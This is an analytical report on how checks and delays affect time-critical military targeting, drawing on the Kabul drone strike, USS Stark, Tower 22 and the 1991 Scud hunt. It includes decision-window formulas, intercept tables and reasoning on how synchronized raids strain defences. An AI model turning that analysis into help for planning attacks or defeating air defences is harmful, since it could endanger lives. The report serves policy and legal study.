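# Deliberate Friction and Engagement Speed in Time-Critical Targeting

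## What time-critical targeting is, and where delay enters it

Time-critical targeting is the practice of attacking targets that an armed force can hit only if it acts within seconds, minutes or a few hours, such as a missile in flight, a drone heading for a base, or a rocket launcher that will drive off once it has fired. Armed forces work hard to shorten the time between seeing such a target and hitting it, but they also add steps that lengthen it, including a second look at the video, an estimate of civilian deaths or a call to a more senior officer. *Deliberate friction* means any step, check or wait added to a lethal decision so that a person considers it before anyone fires. A force that hurries may kill an airliner's passengers, its own pilots or a family in a courtyard, but if it waits, it may lose the target or lose its own people to the attack it failed to stop.

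### The kill chain, and one strike in Kabul

Military staffs divide an attack into six steps, which they call the *kill chain*: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The wording comes from General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's Chief of Staff, who predicted in 1996 that American forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

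The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows the steps well because its timetable is public. General Kenneth McKenzie gave reporters the timetable at a briefing where he also admitted that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Three days before the strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at a gate of Kabul airport.

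*Find* is detection. Intelligence had pointed to a compound in the city and a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching the compound when a white Corolla drove up at 8:52 a.m.

*Fix* means establishing where the target is and what it is. *JP 3-60* (2018), a US Department of Defense manual for targeting across the services, includes *positive identification* in this step. This means being as certain as the rules require, before an attack, that an object is a lawful target. Staff also estimate how long the target will stay vulnerable. In Kabul, the identification was wrong from the start, although the location was never in doubt.

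The *track* step took nearly the whole day. The drones followed the car through repeated stops while men got in and out and loaded objects that the watchers took for explosives. If the drones had lost the car, the staff would have had to return to the *fix* step, and perhaps to *find*.

Most deliberate friction occurs in the *target* step. Staff check the target against the law of war, the no-strike list and the *rules of engagement* (a force's orders on when, against whom and with whose approval it may use force). They estimate harm to civilians, choose a weapon, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and get a decision. The US Department of Defense acknowledges that this work can be time-consuming, and lets staff start it during the earlier steps. In Kabul, the commanders acted under self-defence rules, with "reasonable certainty" as their standard. They chose a single Hellfire missile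 and set its fuse so that it would explode inside the car.

*Engage* covers the order, its transmission and the weapon's flight. The Corolla backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport at 4:51 in the afternoon, and the missile hit it at 4:53. At the start of *assess*, the strike cell (the team running the attack) interpreted a fireball as a second explosion, which would have meant a bomb in the car. Investigators later decided that a propane tank behind the car was the more likely cause.

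McKenzie told the reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", but a few answers later he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions fit, because the strike cell had eight hours to watch the car but only about two minutes after its last stop to see who else was in the yard. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that a careful study of the video revealed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, though he reviewed it without the pressure of the moment. The drones' support teams could pass context to the strike cell only through a secure chat. Said found no violation of law and attributed the result to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His first recommendation, a procedure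 to counter confirmation bias, is a form of deliberate friction.

Five more minutes of the same people looking for the same things probably would not have saved the family, because they had already had eight hours and had only grown more certain of their mistake. Five minutes might have saved the family if somebody had been assigned to search the courtyard for children. But the strike cell believed that the car could reach the airport in moments, and it fired when it did because striking a parked car seemed to put fewer bystanders at risk. The car had nothing to do with the real threat to the airfield, which came under rocket fire the next day from the compound where the surveillance had begun or from close by.

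### Delay that nobody chose

Much of the time spent in a kill chain does not protect anyone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) describes two training flights that Major General Daniel Leaf took part in shortly after the Kosovo war. In the first, a controller talked British Harrier pilots onto a target by voice, landmark by landmark, and they needed about ten minutes to find it. In the second, F-16 pilots received the target's position, elevation and description over a basic data link, and they had it in sight and attacked in under a minute. The extra nine minutes in the first flight did not make the attack more careful. Distance adds the same kind of delay. Leaf remarked that if the aircraft is 20 minutes away, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain.

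During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, more than a dozen NATO countries had a say over targets, and the same article reports that approving each target took 14 days on average. Governments wanted that say, so the step was deliberate, but the average doesn't show how much of the time was spent on scrutiny and how much on waiting for an answer.

In principle a force could cut the first kind of delay and use the time saved for the second. The pilots with the data link could have used a few of their nine minutes to look again. But sometimes the same step accounts for both kinds of delay. In Afghanistan the Air Force began to send live video from Predator drones straight to AC-130 gunships, whose crews could then open fire on arrival without first making a couple of preparatory passes. Previously, analysts at an operations centre or in the United States would have filtered the video first, so the change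 removed their review along with the slow relay.

### Planned and dynamic targeting

The kill chain is a late part of a longer process. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe a cycle of six phases. Commanders set objectives, and staff then develop and vet targets, match weapons to them, assign forces, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the result. The kill chain belongs to the fifth phase. Different staffs conduct several rounds of review before it begins, and studying a single target system, such as an oil industry, can take many months.

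Targets that pass through this cycle in time are *planned*. Staff may schedule the attack for a fixed hour or keep the target "on call", with everything prepared except the time of the attack. *Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that staff found too late, or did not choose in time, for the planned strike cycle. Some are known objects that nobody expected to be able to hit that day, and others are complete surprises. Planned and dynamic targeting differ in how much time the staff has. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating planned with fixed and dynamic with mobile, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets.

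A *time-sensitive target* needs an immediate response because it is dangerous or will soon be gone. In American practice, the overall commander decides in advance which kinds of target qualify, and in doing so accepts a higher risk in attacking them. According to the US Department of Defense, the legal and operational requirements stay the same in dynamic targeting, but staff may know the target in less detail when they fire. A target can also be both urgent and politically sensitive. The manual's example is a ballistic missile site where the expected civilian harm exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement, so there is reason both to fire immediately and to ask a higher authority.

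This report returns to three settings that allow very different amounts of time. Air defence allows the least. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 50 kilometres in 200 seconds, and a ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second covers the same distance in 33. Detection, tracking, transmission and the interceptor's flight use up part of that time. The rest is the *decision window*, the time left for a human choice, which runs from seconds to a few minutes. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, applies the same six steps to counter-drone defence. A small drone is slow, but a defender may not notice it until it is near. At 30 metres a second, a drone three kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, perhaps with others behind it. Strikes on fleeting ground targets allow minutes to hours.

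The elaborate cycle hardly applies in the first two settings. Ekelhof left defensive weapons such as the Patriot missile battery out of her analysis because self-defence allows less time to plan and involves fewer policy constraints. The Kabul strike shows that an attack on a car in a city can also be treated as self-defence. McKenzie explained that, for this reason, crews did not have time to study the target's "pattern of life", as they would before an ordinary counter-terrorism strike. Once commanders judge a threat to be imminent, much of the friction no longer applies, and that judgment may itself be wrong.

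### The case for speed

The theory behind the push for speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the previous one, so the opponent's decisions fit the facts less and less. Boyd's ideas shaped the US Marine Corps' manual *Warfighting*, which treats speed relative to the enemy as a weapon.

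Air forces had a more concrete reason to want speed. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American pilots could find them. General John Jumper, later the Air Force's Chief of Staff, responded by asking for attacks on such targets in "single-digit minutes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Militaries now pursue that speed with artificial intelligence. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, repeats the claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and asks at what pace militaries are "trading deliberation for speed".

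Boyd's argument is strongest when the enemy's actions set the deadline, as with an incoming missile. It gives less support to haste in general. Orientation is one of the loop's four steps, and a crew that gets it wrong, as the one watching the Corolla did, gains nothing by finishing the loop sooner. A check can slow a force down or correct its orientation, depending on what people do during it.

### The case for friction

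Part of the case is legal. A 1907 Hague convention on naval bombardment covered commanders who had to fire at once on military objectives in an undefended port because they could not allow the enemy any delay. It still required them to take all due measures to spare the town. The modern rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. States commonly take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

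The law requires checks but does not specify how long they must take. An operator with twenty seconds must make the checks that fit into that time, and a strike cell with eight hours must do a good deal more. It is harder to say whether a force may use a shortage of time as an excuse when its own choice of sensors, weapons and procedures caused it. The duty to take precautions applies when staff plan an attack as well as when they carry it out, which suggests that it extends to decisions made long before the time pressure begins, but the treaty text does not settle how far back it goes.

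The Protocol does not bind the United States or Israel, which have not joined it. They accept that customary law requires some precautions, but states disagree about the exact scope of that custom, as an Israeli speaker noted in remarks published by the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021). For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions instead of "all feasible" ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber operations, treats this as a different standard. The difference could matter to a ship's captain who has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is an attacker.

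The other part of the case is psychological. In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, described a *moral buffer* that a weapon's interface creates between the operator and the act. The operator can come to feel removed from the killing and less responsible for it, particularly if the software has already recommended the target. She drew on older findings about distance, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people were more willing to give what they believed were painful electric shocks when the victim was out of sight. This reasoning by analogy does not establish how operators behave at a console or that waiting would help. If the screen offers an icon and a button, a ten-second delay only gives the operator more time with the icon. A delay could weaken the buffer only if it made the operator feel closer to what the missile will hit, for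 instance by making him look at the courtyard.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, extends the worry to commanders, who must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, often in very little time. Software that expresses this assessment in figures may lead them to accept a number instead of making the judgment the law requires.

### In the loop and on the loop

The effect of a delay depends on the human's place in the machine's sequence. With a *human in the loop*, nothing fires without a person's approval. With a *human on the loop*, the system fires unless a person stops it, which suits defences against fast missiles. Ekelhof notes that Phalanx guns on warships, Patriot batteries and Israel's Iron Dome can all carry out the entire sequence themselves, from search to confirming the kill. The two arrangements differ most when time runs out while the operator is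 confused, busy or still thinking. What the system does at that point is its *silence rule*. It holds fire if the operator is in the loop and fires if he is on the loop. Extra time for an operator in the loop therefore postpones the shot until he approves it, while extra time for an operator on the loop gives him longer to object but doesn't stop the weapon from firing if he says nothing.

In practice the distinction is not always clear. On some aircraft the crew flick a "consent" switch at the start of a mission, and the electronics then release flares and other countermeasures automatically when they detect jamming. A human has approved the release, but hours early and without knowing the circumstances. American policy does not settle whether such approval is enough. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive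 on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. An official told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If a switch thrown before take-off counts, that could be true even when no human makes a decision in the minutes before a weapon fires.

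## How much time air and drone defences have, and what a pause costs them

An air-defence crew can work out its decision window from a few numbers. Let *D* be the distance at which the crew detects the target, *C* the closest distance at which an intercept is still acceptable, and *v* the target's speed. Then:

decision window = (*D* − *C*) / *v* − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The fraction is the time the target needs to fly from the point of detection to the last point where the crew can usefully stop it. *C* is greater than zero because wreckage keeps flying after an intercept. Ousborne warned in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that debris from very short-range intercepts can damage the ship. If the formula gives a negative result, even instant approval comes too late. The formula assumes that the target flies straight at the defender at constant speed, so a real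 window will differ somewhat.

### Windows for missiles and drones

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's radar horizon for most of its flight. The horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 to 10 metres only within about 28 to 31 kilometres. Defencyclopedia's *How to shoot down anti-ship missiles* (2014), a blog article, gives a distance of about 30 kilometres and a reaction time of 60 to 120 seconds for a subsonic missile and 20 to 40 seconds for a supersonic one.

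At 300 metres a second, a missile takes 90 seconds to fly from 30 kilometres out to an intercept at 3 kilometres. Tracking takes ten of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes five, which leaves the crew 75. If the missile flies at 900 metres a second, the crew has only 15 seconds.

Anti-ship ballistic missiles leave defenders about as little time. American destroyers faced them in the Red Sea after October 2023, when the Houthis, who control part of Yemen, began firing on shipping. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a CBS broadcast in which Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the missiles travel at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, said he could see one coming one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. The Palestine Chronicle quotes Cooper as giving about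 75 seconds from launch to impact. At 1,500 metres a second, a missile covers about 110 kilometres in that time. If a crew aims to hit it 30 kilometres away, needs ten seconds to track it and fires an interceptor that takes 30 seconds to get there, the formula leaves 13 seconds, which is within Smith's range.

Propeller-driven attack drones are far slower, at around 50 metres a second. The drone that hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, appeared on radar about four minutes before the explosion, according to The Washington Post (2025). At that speed it would have been 12 kilometres away then, and a crew with a suitable weapon would have had more than three minutes to decide. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, is slower still but much harder to see. A crew that detects one a kilometre away has perhaps 24 seconds to decide. If the drone comes over a tree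 line 300 metres away, the crew has less than one second.

| Threat | Speed (m/s) | Detection range | Closest intercept | Tracking + interceptor flight | Decision window | Ground lost in a five-second hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 300 | 30 km | 3 km | 10 + 5 s | 75 s | 1,500 m |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 900 | 30 km | 3 km | 10 + 5 s | 15 s | 4,500 m |
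| Anti-ship ballistic missile | 1,500 | 110 km | 30 km | 10 + 30 s | 13 s | 7,500 m |
| One-way attack drone | 50 | 12 km | 1 km | 15 + 5 s | 200 s | 250 m |
| First-person-view drone | 30 | 1 km | 100 m | 5 + 1 s | 24 s | 150 m |

The tracking times, intercept ranges, interceptor flight times and drone speeds are assumed round numbers, as is the first-person-view drone's detection range. Detection range matters most for the slow targets. If the attack drone flies low enough to stay hidden until it is 4 kilometres away, the defenders' window shrinks from 200 seconds to 40.

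### What a five-second hold costs

The distance a missile covers during a pause is a poor measure of the harm by itself. A crew with 75 seconds can let the missile fly 1,500 metres before firing and still shoot it down in the same place, but the crew may lose the chance of a second shot.

Suppose the interceptor averages 600 metres a second against the subsonic missile. To hit the missile at 3 kilometres, the crew must launch when it is 4.5 kilometres away. If the crew wants to see whether the first shot has worked before firing a second, and needs five seconds to tell, the first intercept must happen at 6 kilometres or farther, which means launching when the missile is at least 9 kilometres away. With a five-second hold before each launch, the system must recommend the first shot when the missile is still 12.75 kilometres away. That is 12.5 seconds earlier than without the holds, because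 the holds take 10 seconds and the first interceptor needs another 2.5 to fly the extra distance.

A crew that detects the missile at 30 kilometres has ample time for the holds. A crew that detects it at 15 kilometres, perhaps because of clutter near a coast, has a track when the missile is 12 kilometres away. That leaves time for two shots without the holds but only one with them. If each shot independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, the holds raise the missile's chance of getting through from 9 per cent to 30 per cent.

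With the supersonic missile, there is no time for a second attempt even without a hold, so a careful crew would fire two interceptors together. A hold then makes no difference unless it outlasts the window, in which case the crew loses its only chance to intercept. The same is true of last-ditch guns. In the Red Sea, one American destroyer used its Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun, against a cruise missile about a mile away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers a mile in a little over five seconds, so a five-second hold would have let it hit the ship.

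A force can also make up the time without deciding to fire any faster. Ten more kilometres of warning against the subsonic missile, say from a radar on an aircraft, add 33 seconds, which is longer than six such holds. Faster interceptors and quicker tracking also help. Some preparation can happen before an attack is launched. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez, who commanded a carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that a Houthi surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before an attack. According to Defense One (2025), Cooper said that in one case headquarters used data from a ship at least three times to adjust the ship's radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before it went into danger.

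### Many targets at once

Twenty drones approach a base, and the crew has 60 seconds to approve shots. One operator, spending five seconds on each drone, can review only twelve in that time. The silence rule then determines whether the system holds fire on the other eight, 40 per cent of the raid, or engages them without human review.

Minimum holds enforced by a clock can run in parallel. The software can start twenty five-second timers at once, and all twenty expire together with 55 seconds to spare. The delays therefore don't add up, contrary to the usual objection that a raid will overwhelm any force that uses holds. The demands on the operator's attention do add up, however, and parallel timers give him no more time to look at each drone. To get through the whole raid, he could spend only three seconds on each.

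An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who cannot verify a machine's work becomes a rubber stamp, and that the force accepts the delay without getting the protection. That seems too strong for drone defence. Three seconds is too little to check the sensor data behind a track, but it may be enough to notice that one of the twenty tracks is flying away from the base or following the route of an expected friendly aircraft. The operator could also judge the raid as a whole and spend his time on the two or three tracks that do not fit. A second operator would help more directly, since two people spending five seconds on each drone can deal with 24 in a minute.

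Many ships can guide missiles at only a few targets at a time, so the number of guidance channels sometimes limits the rate of fire more than the operator does. If a ship has two channels and each engagement occupies one for ten seconds, it can engage only about twelve targets in a minute, however fast its crew approves them. Checking the next target while both channels are busy then adds almost no delay.

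An attacker will try to make its weapons arrive together. Ousborne reported that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising anti-ship missiles that could adjust their thrust or route for near-simultaneous arrival. The spacing between incoming weapons matters more than their total number. Task & Purpose reported that the destroyer USS Carney faced twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, which averages one every 43 minutes. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, described a mixed raid in which two destroyers defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile without injury or damage. These successes are good evidence that crews can cope with short windows, but weak evidence about whether they could cope with twenty drones in a minute.

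### Automatic modes

Crews can avoid the queue by letting the weapon fire by itself. Phalanx can do this against missiles, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). In its manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator pulls the trigger. The crew therefore chooses, before the missile arrives, whether the gun will have a human in the loop or on the loop. An older U.S. Navy page describes a later version of the gun that keeps a person in the loop against small boats, helicopters and small aircraft. These targets are slower than missiles and more often turn out to be innocent, so the delay does less harm and the extra check is more useful.

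Aegis, the radar and command system on American cruisers and destroyers, allows more levels of automation. The crew writes rules in advance about a track's speed, height, course and identity. Depending on the mode, the computer can recommend firing at any track that fits the rules, or fire by itself. Ousborne recommended this approach for ship defence in general, with operators controlling weapons through "preestablished doctrine" because they could not expect to react to each threat in real time. But Smith's account of his 9 to 15 seconds implies that, at least on the USS Mason, a captain still decided whether to fire at ballistic missiles.

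Patriot, the American ground-based missile system, can also engage automatically or wait for an operator. Crews have most reason to choose the automatic setting against ballistic missiles, although commanders had to reconsider how much autonomy to give it after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and filters out those heading for open ground, so the crew has fewer launches to consider. Both systems can engage on their own, but a crew may not have selected that mode on a given night.

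Interceptor drones, which Ukraine brought into wide use in 2025, give crews more time to decide whether to strike than they have with missiles they cannot recall. A pilot usually steers the interceptor toward its target by video, sometimes with automatic homing at the end. Because he can break off until the last moment, he can launch first and identify the target during the flight. For a base under attack by slow drones, a recallable interceptor may therefore be a better way to gain thinking time than a hold before launch.

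The missile rows of the table provide most of the support for exempting defensive systems from any fixed wait. The attack drone's row provides little, provided that the defenders see the drone in time and have a weapon to use against it.

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its aircraft had flown some 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months without attacking an American warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

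The formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, gives an almost minute-by-minute timetable. Another American unit had been reporting the aircraft for about an hour before the Stark's radar picked it up at 20:58. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, answered "No, wait". At 21:05, the Mirage turned toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The Mirage fired its first missile at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles according to the Naval Institute. Moncrief saw the turn on radar in the same minute and ordered the warnings. The operator sent them at 21:08, as the pilot was firing again. The first missile struck at 21:09.

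Moncrief's "No, wait" postponed a check, although it sounds like deliberate friction and may make it look as if the Stark's crew deliberated too long. The rules of engagement required ships to ask an unidentified aircraft who it was and what it intended, and to repeat the question until they had a satisfactory answer. The public chronology records no other attempt to find out in the five minutes before the first call went out. Moncrief and the rest of the watch had assumed that the fighter would fly past.

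The destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach three days earlier, according to the Naval Institute. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the Coontz asked it to identify itself. While waiting for a reply, the crew turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which throws up a cloud of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar. Waiting therefore did not reduce the crew's ability to respond. The pilot never turned toward the ship.

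The Stark had done little of this. Phalanx was in standby, nobody was at the weapons control officer's console, and the technician who operated Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and not returned. A sailor needed about 45 seconds to arm the chaff launchers, and did so only in the last minute or so. The ship held a steady course throughout, and the missiles came in near the edge of the arc Phalanx could cover. An electronic-warfare operator had silenced the missile alarm because it went off too easily.

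The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had only a few seconds for defensive measures after a lookout saw the missile. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said Phalanx was being switched from manual to automatic at the time, but the inquiry found that it had stayed in standby for the whole attack. Those few seconds were the end of a much longer window. A missile launched 42 kilometres away at 300 metres a second takes about 140 seconds to arrive, and it crosses the radar horizon with about 100 seconds left. It is doubtful that the Stark's sensors would have shown it clearly by then, since trials around that time found that ships of its class sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets.

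Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* preferred shooting down the aircraft before it could fire. The crew would have had a larger target than a missile, at longer range, but they would have had to kill a pilot from a friendly air force based on his course and radar signals. Waiting for proof of hostile intent endangered the ship, and no better procedure would have removed that danger entirely. Even so, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the combat system could have protected the ship without it first being hit "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

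The main fault was therefore poor readiness, made worse by a failure to recognise the attack. A five-second hold would have made no difference to a crew that had nobody at the console. The attack made later crews more aware of the danger of waiting. An American cruiser shot down Iran Air 655 the following year, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the Stark as part of the context for that shootdown in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

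### Tower 22, 2024

At 5:35 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Two days later, AP's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken* (2024) reported the first official explanation. Officials who had seen a preliminary report said the defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base and let it pass. If that were right, Tower 22 would be a clear case of a force that held fire to protect its own aircraft and suffered casualties as a result.

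Within about a week, other officials contradicted this account. They believed the drone had flown too low for the base to detect, according to a Washington Post article in The Spokesman-Review. An airman who had served there the year before told The Intercept (2024) that one of the radars had been broken 80 per cent of the time.

The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post obtained and described in 2025, supports neither version completely. The radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31. The watch team and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. The soldiers told investigators they had not seen an attack drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. Investigators blamed the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess" the contact. The friendly drone distracted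 the crew, but the investigation, as the Post describes it, does not show that anyone mistook the hostile drone for an American one.

A faster decision could not have led to a shot either, because Tower 22 had only electronic systems for jamming drones or pushing them off course. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had turned down a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It also refused a radar that would have been better at detecting drones.

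The crew could still have tried jamming the drone and, more importantly, sounded the alarm. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base had received a report that local militias were discussing a drone attack. If the object had turned out to be a bird, people sent to the bunkers would only have lost some sleep, so the crew did not need to be sure it was a drone. But an enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". This is the one place where something like a requirement for higher approval may have done harm, by holding up a warning to the base's own troops that nobody had any reason to delay. The Army later assigned more leaders to the base and cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight.

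At Tower 22, detection was poor, readiness was worse, and deliberation about whether to fire never began. Some bases have remained in a similar position. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that major installations in the United States had no protection against drones because of confusion over which ones the law covered (Military Times, *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says*, 2026). Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where three-quarters of the world's F-35 pilots train, was not designated as covered.

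## What delay costs against mobile and fleeting ground targets

Crews hunting a mobile launcher have to hit it before it drives away, whereas air defenders have to hit a target before it reaches them. *Dwell time* is how long a mobile target stays where an attacker can find and hit it. The attacker seldom knows the dwell time in advance, so a pause lowers the chance of a hit by an amount he can only estimate.

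### A model of the loss

Suppose that launchers leave at random moments, after a mean dwell time *T*. The chance that one is still there after a time *t* is:

P(still there) = exp(−*t* / *T*)

If *T* is 30 minutes and the kill chain takes 20, the launcher is still there in 51 per cent of attempts. A ten-minute review would cut that to 37 per cent, which means one more lost target for every seven attempts. A five-second hold would lower the 51 per cent by only about 0.14 of a percentage point, or one target in 700 attempts, although the same hold could let a missile through a ship's defences.

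An extra minute of delay matters most when the kill chain takes about as long as the target stays. With a 20-minute chain and a mean dwell time of 30 minutes, it lowers the chance that the weapon arrives in time by 1.7 percentage points. If targets stay for four hours on average, the drop is only 0.4 points, because most would still be there a minute later. If they stay for five minutes on average, the drop is 0.3 points, because nearly all of them have already left.

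Trained launcher crews don't leave their firing positions at random times. Suppose a crew always drives off ten minutes after firing. An attacker who needs nine minutes to strike can pause for up to a minute and still hit the launcher every time, but with any longer pause will always miss it. Real attackers' times vary, so the share of strikes that arrive in time falls steadily as the pause gets longer. If a strike is equally likely to take any time between 5 and 15 minutes, half of the strikes arrive in time. A five-second pause lowers that share by 0.8 of a percentage point, a one-minute pause lowers it by ten points, and a five-minute pause loses every target.

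An attacker who arrives late can still search for the target, but the search area grows with the square of the time the target has had to move. The Pentagon estimated that an Iraqi Scud launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, which gave an aircraft 78 square miles to search, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. At the same speed, the area is 20 square miles after five minutes and 314 after twenty. The actual areas would be smaller, because roads and terrain limit where a heavy truck can drive.

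### The Scud hunt of 1991

Before the Gulf War, American planners believed that a Scud crew would need half an hour to pack up and leave after firing, according to Time's *Iraq*. That would have left enough time for a satellite to spot the launch and aircraft to reach the site. Iraqi crews were much quicker. They had also cut the time to set up and fire from as much as 90 minutes to under half an hour, according to the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*. They hid launchers in culverts and under highway bridges, and put out convincing decoys.

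Coalition aircraft circled over kill boxes, zones where planners expected launchers, and tried to strike after a launch but before the crew got away. Aircrews saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a Pentagon study that PBS excerpts. The RAND study repeats the figures but describes the 42 events as sightings of launchers. That overstates how close the pilots came to success, because a pilot who sees a flash many miles away at night still has to find the launcher.

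In the survey, Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen blamed the sensors. Crews were extremely unlikely to find a launcher even when they had coordinates for a small area almost immediately, because a launcher looked much like any other truck on infrared and radar. The crews were already overhead looking for targets, so the need for approval is very unlikely to have stopped them in the other 34 cases.

British and American special forces also searched on the ground. When a British team found a target, it sent a message to the air control centre in Riyadh. The centre passed the message to a radar aircraft, which passed it to the strike aircraft. The bombs fell 50 minutes or more after the team had identified the target. If launchers stayed in place for a mean of 30 minutes, only 19 per cent would still be there after 50. We don't know how much of the 50 minutes was spent on approval, but the relay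 and the flight must account for a good part of it. The teams responded by bypassing the chain and firing their own Milan anti-tank missiles at launchers.

The coalition reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. Most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds, according to GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a US Defense Department paper. Keaney and Cohen found no indisputable proof that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. About half of the weapons were aimed at possible hiding places and only 15 per cent at suspected launchers, according to The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is*. Infrared operators mistook herds of goats for launchers. With the same sensors, a faster kill chain would mostly have hit false targets sooner.

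The hunt may still have made the Iraqi crews fire less. They launched 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards. But launches increased again in the last week of the war. After the first week, the rate against Israel was also about the same as the rate against the Arab states, even though special forces searched only the area facing Israel. That counts against the claim that the ground teams suppressed the launches, but the aircraft patrolled both areas and may have done so. The teams had more success politically, because their presence helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war.

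### The chances to strike bin Laden

Before September 2001, American intelligence located Osama bin Laden several times. The only weapons ready to use were Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships in the Arabian Sea, which could launch within a few hours of receiving target data, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*. The missiles then had to fly to Afghanistan, so officials needed to know where he would be later that day, which was much harder to establish than his current location.

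Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies on 7 August 1998. The next day the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senior officials that al-Qaeda's leaders would probably gather at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan. The officials quickly agreed to attack the meeting, and ships fired missiles at the camps on 20 August. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people but probably missed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, by a few hours. Nobody established why, but some officials in Washington suspected that a Pakistani official had warned him. If so, a quicker launch might not have helped.

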